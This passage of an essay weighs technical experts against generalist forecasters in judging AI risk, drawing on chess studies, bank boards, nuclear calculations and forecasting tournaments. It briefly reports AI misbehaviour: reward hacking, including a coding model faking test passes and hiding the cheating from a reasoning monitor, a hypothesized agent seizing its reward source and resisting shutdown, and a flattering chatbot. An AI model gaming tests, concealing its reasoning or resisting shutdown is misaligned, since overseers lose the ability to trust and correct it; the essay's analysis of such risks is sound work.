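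The chess results are less damning to expertise than they first appear, because they show experts falling below their own ability rather than below that of beginners. With the familiar solution on the board, candidate masters did as badly as average players did on an easier version of the problem. Stronger players also resisted the effect better. Every grandmaster found the short solution, and a player rated 100 points lower than another had roughly a quarter of the odds of finding it. Bilalić and colleagues repeated the test with four positions closer to those in ordinary games, and only 8% of international masters and grandmasters missed the best move, against 31% of masters and 65% of candidate masters. On a fifth, easier position, all the experts found the best move, while some of the average players got stuck on the familiar one.

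The short solution was a known pattern in chess, and the researchers think grandmasters found it because they had stored it better in memory. Nobody can have stored the pattern of a new kind of failure, so more expertise would help AI researchers in the same way only with failures that resemble something already known, even if it is rare.

In an experiment closer to the dispute about AI, Bilalić and colleagues gave three positions to twelve chess players who specialized in one line of play. In the first position a standard plan worked, and in the second a small change ruled it out. All twelve got both right. The third position kept that change but added others that made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and the other eight players did not. Most players had mentioned the plan and then dismissed it. Similarly, a researcher who dismissed a danger for a good reason,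 such as that models could not plan far enough ahead to deceive anyone, might keep dismissing it after that reason no longer applied.

The effect also depends on the familiar answer being good enough. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave experts and novices positions in which the familiar move was either useful or a blunder. When it was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. If this carries over to AI, experts should notice quickly when a standard fix makes things visibly worse, but they would be more likely to overlook a failure when the fix seems to work.

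### When the task itself changes

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. Others were deeper, such as having whoever played the lowest card, rather than the highest, lead the next round. The deep changes disrupted experts more than novices, and the superficial ones disrupted novices more. The experts presumably had more to unlearn because their practiced routines relied on the old rules.

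Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt found that waitresses and bartenders judged the angle of the water surface in a tilted container less accurately than people who had served fewer drinks. Jennifer Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998) reports a similar disadvantage of knowledge in word puzzles where people see three words and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them. The answer to "plate", "broken" and "shot" is "glass", but a baseball fan may think first of home plate. People who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles designed to mislead in this way.

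Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies tested people outside their field of expertise. A bridge player is not yet an expert in a game with new rules, and knowing baseball does not make someone an expert in word puzzles. The bridge experts also still beat the novices at the altered game, though their advantage shrank.

The objection is sound for chess masters but offers little reassurance about AI. People who judge novel AI failures often learned on much older kinds of software, so they are working outside the field where they earned their reputation. The bridge study suggests that a veteran would cope well if a new system differed only on the surface, but would lose more of her advantage if it worked on different principles. She might still judge it better than a beginner.

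Wiley and Jolly (2003) later tried the puzzles on pairs. In *When two heads are better than one expert*, they report one case in which knowledgeable participants seemed to do better with a partner than alone. Misleading knowledge may do less harm when someone else is also searching for the answer.

### Missing what one is not looking for

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and more than half of those had looked straight at it. People often cite the study as proof that experts miss what they don't expect.

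The study does not show that expertise caused the radiologists to miss the gorilla. The researchers also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the study along with 13 other papers and concluded that too few people in either group had noticed the gorilla to settle whether expertise matters. The radiologists were also looking for nodules, as the researchers had asked.

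Experts can miss unexpected problems even if their expertise isn't the cause. In another experiment in the review, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass. Two-thirds failed to report the mass, and their years of experience made no difference. What they were looking for seems to have mattered more. In a study of 60 patients with known lesions, specialists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of about 55 of the 60 patients.

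Fingerprint analysts provide clearer evidence that training can keep people from noticing something. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professional analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of fingerprints matched. For half of each group, the last pair contained a gorilla that covered most of one print and looked like thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 professionals did, although the professionals spent about twice as long on the pair. For the other participants, the gorilla was small and at the edge of the print. Six of 20 professionals and four of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be chance.

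The professionals were much better at the job itself, judging 93% of the pairs correctly against 69% for the novices. Robson and Tangen think the professionals missed the large gorilla because of their skill. Professionals learn to ignore thick ridges because fingers press harder at some times than at others. The finding is fragile because the groups were small and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only people who mentioned the gorilla without prompting.

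Experience can also help people notice the unexpected. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Police officers learn about dangers such as guns, whereas fingerprint analysts learn to disregard thick ridges. Technical experts in AI may likewise be quicker than other people to notice an anomaly that resembles a known fault, but slower to notice one that resembles the odd phrasing or stray text they have learned to treat as noise.

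### Bank boards under uncertainty

Organizations seldom allow such clean tests, but their decisions have real consequences. Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When experts become liabilities*, followed 1,307 local US banks from 1996 to 2012, a period that included two recessions. They recorded each director's professional background and whether the bank failed. They counted directors who had worked mainly in banking as domain experts. Boards averaged about ten directors, and most included at least two bankers. The other directors were often lawyers, physicians or other local professionals.

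Across all the banks, the share of bankers on the board had no clear relationship with survival. But among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, those with a higher share of bankers on the board were more likely to fail. Almandoz and Tilcsik looked at three sources of uncertainty: rapid growth in assets, lending in unusual markets with atypical clients, and intense local competition.

A simplified formula shows how both findings can be true:

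log-odds of failure = a + b·E + c·U + d·E·U

- E is the share of bankers on the board.
- U is the level of uncertainty, from 0 to 1.
- a, b, c and d are numbers that a statistician estimates from the data.

The effect of adding bankers is b + d·U, so it depends on uncertainty, U. In an invented example where b is 0 and d is 2, raising the share of bankers from 20% to 50% does not change the odds of failure for a bank with no uncertainty. At the highest level of uncertainty, the same increase adds 0.6 to the log-odds of failure, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If most banks face little uncertainty, an average over all of them will show little or no effect.

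The two researchers developed their explanation partly from interviews with 73 bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants, according to IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016), a summary from Almandoz's business school. Some interviewees described the "baggage" that bankers brought from earlier jobs, which kept them from looking at a situation with fresh eyes. This is entrenchment in Dane's sense. For example, a director who had succeeded with construction loans might press for more of them after the market had changed.

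The second mechanism was overconfidence. In *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016), Almandoz and Tilcsik describe a strong belief among expert directors that "almost every deal is doable". They suggest that such confidence spreads when experts sit together. Boards also give experts special authority, which may tempt them to hide gaps in their knowledge. More accurate experts can still be overconfident. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which information technology experts and students answered questions about the industry with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

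The third mechanism was a lack of disagreement. On boards with many bankers, directors from other professions tended to defer to colleagues with long banking careers, and one chief executive said that such boards "won't really call each other out". On a board with few bankers, non-experts could ask for a fuller explanation without offending anyone.

A bank that plans to take more risks may recruit more bankers, so the plan rather than the bankers might cause its failure. Almandoz and Tilcsik adjusted for banks' different tendencies to have expert-heavy boards and for overall professional diversity, which differs from the share of experts. A board of five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians is as diverse as one with two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians, but it has more than twice as many domain experts. The link between expert-heavy boards and failure remained after both adjustments.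 Still, nobody assigned directors to banks at random, so some unrecorded difference between the banks could explain part of it.

The evidence for the mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the link. People in the industry recognize entrenchment, overconfidence and deference, but the interviews cannot show which of the three caused any particular bank to fail. Bankers may also just be more willing to lend than physicians are, and no less able to see the danger.

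Boards can also have too little expertise. *Why Your Board Should Include a Long-Tenured Director*, by John, Bonini and colleagues, cites Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Seven of its twelve directors had served for at least 13 years, but no director had specific banking experience until one joined a few months before the collapse. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, by Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), recommends that supervisors measure and report how competent bank boards are. It mentions Credit Suisse, which made the head of a pharmaceutical company its vice chairman years before its own crisis in 2023. These cases do not contradict Almandoz and Tilcsik's larger study. Most boards in that sample had at least two bankers, so it provides little evidence about boards with none. Almandoz and Tilcsik also recommend balancing experts with people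 from other fields, not avoiding experts.

An AI company deciding whether to release a model often faces all three kinds of uncertainty, because it grows fast, cannot foresee how customers will use its product and competes fiercely. By analogy, a release committee made up almost entirely of technical experts would be more likely to underrate the danger than one with several outsiders who felt free to ask questions. The analogy has limits. Bad loans are among the oldest causes of bank failure, so the bankers did not overlook a new kind of failure, though they may have misjudged a familiar danger in unfamiliar conditions. Deference among board members also cannot explain the answers that experts give alone and anonymously in a survey.

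### Does feeling like an expert close the mind?

In 2015, the social psychologist Victor Ottati and colleagues proposed that feeling like an expert can by itself make people less open-minded, which they called the "earned dogmatism" effect. They argued that because people expect experts to hold firm opinions, those who feel expert allow themselves to be more dogmatic. In some of the experiments, people who had just done well on an easy political quiz described themselves as less open to other political views than people who had done badly on a hard one.

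When Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of this work in 2018, he found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. The idea might explain why a famous scientist brushes aside a question about AI risk that a less famous colleague would consider, but the results are too mixed to reliably predict how any particular person will react. The experiments also changed people's sense of their own expertise for only a few minutes, which is very different from a career spent building AI systems.

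### What might keep an expert flexible

If Dane is right that work that keeps changing makes schemas less rigid, machine learning researchers should be less entrenched than people in slower fields, because they have had to learn new methods every few years. But a researcher can keep learning new methods and still ask the same question of each one, such as whether it improves performance. Dane's other condition, attention to matters outside the field, may be harder to meet, since many of them are unfamiliar with basic concepts from AI safety.

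Entrenchment can also make people too suspicious. A risk specialist who has spent ten years thinking about deceptive AI has a well-practised schema too. When she sees the falling test score, she may immediately suspect that the model is hiding its abilities, and then read every odd answer as further evidence when the real cause is a corrupted file. Nothing in the chess experiments suggests that a frightening first idea holds attention less firmly than a reassuring one.

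One experiment suggests that experts can use their knowledge better when they know they are dealing with something new. Stacy Wood and John Lynch gave people information about a new allergy medicine. Larrick and Feiler report that those who already knew a lot about the subject learned less than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When given a cue that the information was new, the knowledgeable people paid close attention and learned more than the others. Experts who study a published report of a strange AI failure get such a cue, but the engineer looking at a lower test score doesn't, so she would have to suspect that the failure was new before her knowledge could help her understand it.

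## The case for relying on technical experts

Defenders of technical experts argue that an engineer needs some idea of what a system can do before she can suspect that a failure is new. When a harm has never occurred, there are no past cases to count, so the best remaining evidence is how the system works. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out which failures it permits and which it rules out, while other people can only imagine failures.

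Suppose a member of the public fears that a chatbot plots against its users between conversations. A technical expert knows that this cannot happen as described, because an ordinary language model does no computing between requests and its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed while people use it. But the expert would also see that an AI agent with permission to save files could write notes and use them to continue a plan in a later session. Most outsiders would probably find the two scenarios equally plausible.

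The most ambitious version of this argument comes from mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to reverse engineer the computations inside a model. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues hoped that such work might lead to "anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models", as the blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. In the same passage, they acknowledged that a model's creators often discover new behavior in it years after training.

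### Reward hacking

The defenders' best example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and Clark and Amodei had assumed that the agent would finish the race to earn them. Instead, it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

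Nine years later, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a more serious case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They were training a model to write programs, which automatic tests checked. The model learned to make a program quit early in a way that the checking software counted as a pass. The researchers noticed because a second model was reading the first one's written reasoning. When they penalized reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it, much as happened in Google's 2026 training run.

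Someone who understands the training method could have predicted the cheating without ever having seen a case. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time. In a simplified version, where each strategy grows in proportion to the reward it earns, the odds that the model cheats after n rounds of training are:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (h / w)ⁿ

- h is the average reward for cheating.
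- w is the average reward for honest work.

Suppose the model finds the trick in one attempt out of 1,000, the trick always passes, and honest programs pass 20% of the time. The odds of cheating then grow fivefold each round, and after five rounds the model cheats in about 76% of its attempts. Real training is more complicated, but the formula also suggests repairing the test, which lowers h so that cheating is no longer rewarded.

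*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei wrote with Chris Olah and others, described reward hacking as a general hazard some months before the boat result. This is close to the best support for the argument from mechanism, because the people building the systems named the problem, found instances of it and knew why it happened.

Technical experts don't find every problem first, though. An April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users to an extreme degree and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users complained, according to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely contributed. This mechanism was already familiar, and it explained the failure well afterwards.

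### Three pioneers who disagree

If technical knowledge settled how dangerous advanced AI is, the people who know the most should agree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. His main reason for worry was technical. Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn, and he told the BBC it was as if "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it". In late 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described a much larger-scale form of reward hacking in 2023. He argued that a capable agent trained to maximize reward might seize control of whatever supplies the reward, then stop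 people from switching the agent off.

LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Earlier that year he had written that before worrying about systems much smarter than people, researchers needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He compared the worry to demanding safe passenger jets in 1925, when engineers could not have made jets safe because no one had invented the turbojet.

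LeCun's comparison is also a good argument from mechanism. All three men think you have to understand how a system works to say how it might fail, but they disagree about how the dangerous systems of the future will work. LeCun expects today's language models to be a dead end and thinks engineers will be able to build limits into what comes after them. Hinton and Bengio think something close to current methods may be enough to produce dangerous systems. Detailed knowledge of existing networks does not settle the disagreement, because each position is partly a forecast of what people will invent.

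The split doesn't refute the argument from mechanism, but it seriously weakens a simpler rule, that the public should believe whoever knows the technology best. Following that rule could lead a government to prepare for a one-in-five chance of extinction or to ignore the subject. It doesn't help much that two of the three are worried, because three colleagues with overlapping careers are hardly a representative sample. Outsiders have to look at the experts' reasons and at what kind of reasons they are. Nuclear physics has a longer record than AI of experts making claims about unprecedented events.

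### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the atom for power was "talking moonshine". He had reasons for this view. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at Rutherford's laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), far more than the half an MeV the proton had carried. But a nucleus is very small and repels protons, so only about one proton in a hundred million split anything, and the experimenters put in roughly three million times as much energy as they got out.

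Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*, and it annoyed him. By his own account, he was out walking soon afterwards when he thought of neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron would become two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

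Szilard did not know which element would do this, but he applied for a patent in 1934. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium, which made a chain reaction possible. Four years later, a reactor in Chicago sustained one.

Rutherford's figures for protons were sound, but he wrongly dismissed every method, including any not yet thought of, because one was inefficient. This looks a good deal like entrenchment, though one anecdote can't establish that. Defenders of technical expertise can fairly reply that another physicist, Szilard, corrected him using knowledge that a layman did not have. On the other hand, Szilard had recently read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs. Wells had noticed the danger without knowing a mechanism for it, so he could not have said whether it was real.

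### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

While designing the first atomic bombs, physicists worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that this fusion might heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Their wartime calculations reassured them. In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a full argument that this would not happen.

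They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation:

S = energy lost / energy gained

If S is above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei moving fast enough would react almost every time they touched, and that every reaction would release 17.7 MeV, the most that any of the likely reactions could.

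Even so, S stayed above 1. It fell as the temperature rose, to a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV (over 100 billion degrees). That margin is not comfortable, so they also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature to matter. It would have to heat a sphere of air with a radius of about 57 meters, which by a rough calculation would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, about a million times what fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb. Even if someone built a bomb that big, hot electrons would also pass energy to light, which would drain the reaction.

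Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They added that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, reworked the problem with better data and ruled out a spreading detonation in the air or the oceans. Their work is better evidence than the planet's survival, since nobody would have been left to record its destruction.

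Neither Rutherford in 1933 nor the three physicists in 1946 had a precedent to go on. But a critic of the 1946 calculation could take its assumptions one at a time, replace a guess with a measurement and see whether S was still above 1. Rutherford gave listeners no way to check his remark for methods he had not considered, so they could only trust him. Hinton's 10% to 20% and LeCun's dismissal are more like Rutherford's remark, because neither is based on a calculation that someone else could rerun.

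### Castle Bravo

Calculations can also be wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

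The usual explanation is that the designers failed to examine an assumption. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which was known to produce tritium, a fusion fuel. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but it also produces tritium when bombarded by fast neutrons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider in court, repeats a version of this story and asks whether the collider's safety calculations might contain a similar flaw.

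The story is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern computer codes at Los Alamos show lithium-7 adding little to Bravo's yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore checked this with separate codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials' behavior under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be fully known.

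Part of the old story is true. Nobody had studied tritium production from lithium-7 in detail before the test. A paper published by coincidence on the day of the explosion reported a value of 50 millibarns (a unit for how readily a nucleus reacts) for one part of the effect. By July, Los Alamos had estimated the whole effect at 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302. The designers had left something out, and it was an obvious possible cause. The explanation spread through popular histories and the laboratory's own documents for decades, apparently because it was so plausible.

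This account gives less reason to trust technical experts than the textbook version does. Some of the best physicists in the world made an explicit calculation that was off by a factor of more than two, and their successors, with full access to the records, believed the wrong explanation for the error. If the 1946 calculation had underestimated the energy gained by the same factor of about 2.5, its lowest value of S would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.64. It was protected against such an error because it already exaggerated the gains and because no bomb could come near the temperature in question. It also had to show only that one quantity was larger than another, an easier task than that of Bravo's designers, who had to get the actual number right.

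*The Black Hole Case* takes its use of Bravo from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who suggested including the chance of such mistakes in the estimate itself:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the total chance is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw, so the one-in-a-billion figure hardly matters. But the better estimate depends on a guess about how often arguments of this kind are wrong, and physicists have no special skill at making that guess.

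### Does AI have a theory good enough?

Developers can calculate some things about AI in advance. The error a language model makes when predicting text falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power C to train it:

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

Here L is the error, b is negative, and researchers estimate a, b and c from small models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. This is a real but modest theory, and it became more trustworthy because its prediction could have failed. But the error is an average over a lot of text, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the model will deceive its operators.

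To calculate the effects of training, researchers would need to know how a model works inside. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain completely how the parts of a model produce its behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a full account has proved difficult, and that the team has shifted much of its effort to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text work better, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Lindsey also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so an attempt to shape a model's character may change its behavior only in narrow situations, which suggests that developers cannot yet calculate what training will do.

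Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. By contrast, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how networks compute and should keep going. Both camps accept that nobody fully understands how networks compute yet.

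Some of the field's basic assumptions are also in doubt. For years many researchers believed in superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. A leading piece of evidence was a circuit that Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says they misread it. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, but he now estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one large language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, that would be good news, but it would also mean that experts relied on a mistaken explanation for years, much as the weapons laboratories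 did with lithium-7.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges another assumption, that each direction in a model's internal activity stands for one concept. If it did, pushing the activity further in one direction should produce more of the same behavior, but Hewitt found a single direction that produced four different behaviors depending on how hard he pushed. A safety calculation that relied on this assumption could go wrong without anyone noticing, even if the rest of it was careful.

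Technical experts can find problems that outside tests miss, even when they only partly understand how a model works. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous information, and a lower score on a test suggests they have succeeded. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined the insides of models after such treatment and found that most of the methods tried appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Finding this required technical knowledge that forecasting experience does not provide.

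The closest AI parallel to the 1946 argument is the claim that current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. This was METR's main reason for agreeing in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also argued that the catastrophe they feared was out of reach, but they could give a figure for how far out of reach it was. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI models, and the models are getting more capable.

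## The case for generalist forecasters

No one can calculate how close AI models are to being able to cause a catastrophe, so someone has to estimate the risk by judgment. Advocates of generalist forecasting would give the most weight to people with proven forecasting records. A good generalist still reads what specialists have written, considers how often similar arguments have turned out right, and settles on a probability. In this view, estimating probabilities is a separate skill from knowing a subject, and few specialists have tested how well they do it.

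### Tetlock's political experts

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent about 20 years testing the predictions of 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who averaged more than 12 years of experience. He asked them questions with checkable answers, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and they gave a probability for each answer. Some accounts report 28,000 predictions and others 82,361, because the larger number counts every probability separately and most questions had three.

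He compared the experts with random guessing, which gives every answer the same probability, and with simple rules that always predicted more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the rules (his and Dan Gardner's *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound, 2011). Formal statistical models beat everyone. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that 15% of the events experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, while more than a quarter of those they had called a sure thing did not. Neither years of experience nor access to classified information made a difference.

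Knowledge helped forecasters in Tetlock's study more than the study's reputation suggests. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did badly but others did worse. Undergraduates who had read short briefings did far worse than the experts. Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of someone who reads a good news magazine attentively, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing beyond that.

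The better and worse forecasters differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called them foxes and hedgehogs, after an old line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and were comfortable saying "maybe". Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rules, though never by much, while hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. According to Epstein, hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty and got worse with experience, because knowing more made it easier to fit any event into their theory.

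An AI researcher who estimates the chance of catastrophe this century is also making a long-range forecast in her own field. An engineer who dismisses every danger because a model only predicts text would be a hedgehog in Tetlock's sense, and so would a risk specialist who predicts catastrophe from one theory of how capable agents behave. But Tetlock's experts forecast elections, wars and economies, so his results can't show that technical specialists would do as badly.

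### Finding the superforecasters

In 2011 a US intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five teams competed to forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, Good Judgment, started with about 2,400 volunteers. After the first year it picked roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and had them work in small groups.

The leaders of a tournament may simply have been lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) uses simulations to show that when many people compete, the winner is often not one of the most accurate forecasters. Suppose each of 100 events has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random can expect a worse score of 0.26, but has about a 14% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 20 such people in the contest, at least one will beat the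 perfect forecaster about 95% of the time.

Good Judgment checked for luck by scoring the same people again. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, but only about 2% would have done so by luck. This is good evidence that they were skilled at the kind of question used in the tournament.

Superforecasters usually take the outside view first and only then consider what is special about the case. If one in ten comparable leaders loses office within a year, a forecaster asked whether a president will do so starts at 10% and might move to 20% because of recent protests. Somebody who starts with the protests could say 60%, because the news gives many reasons why the president might lose office and seldom mentions leaders who survived similar trouble. According to a summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, his forecasters generally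 overestimated the chance of change, and experts did so more than people forecasting outside their field. Advocates think that starting with the outside view would also keep forecasters from giving too much weight to a detailed story about AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT tested how superforecasters and experts judged dangers that had never occurred. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology up to 2100, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories and generalists who studied existential risk at think tanks. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. They then moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

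The organizers couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) explains the reasoning behind the second bonus. If skilled forecasters expect one another to look for the truth, each does best by looking for it too. In a randomized experiment on questions with known answers, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as Brier scoring did. But it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, because people who predict that mistake still earn the bonus.

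The table gives median forecasts for 2100, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
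| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratios were similar for AI and nuclear war. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Part of the gap over AI therefore seems to come from a general attitude to extreme events, which knowledge of AI would not explain.

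The organizers had expected discussion to bring the groups closer together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of it barely changed either group's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried others would be. The groups often agreed on near-term questions. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

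### Twenty-two people look for their disagreement

Some readers of the XPT results thought the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worry. Others thought the experts had talked too much to people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested both explanations with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

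Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom the organizers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%. The sceptics read essays on the dangers of AI and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31.

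The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover short of that, and one gave no reason.

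Misunderstanding does not explain this well, because in a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group expected it in 2045.

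Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad on average:

| Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

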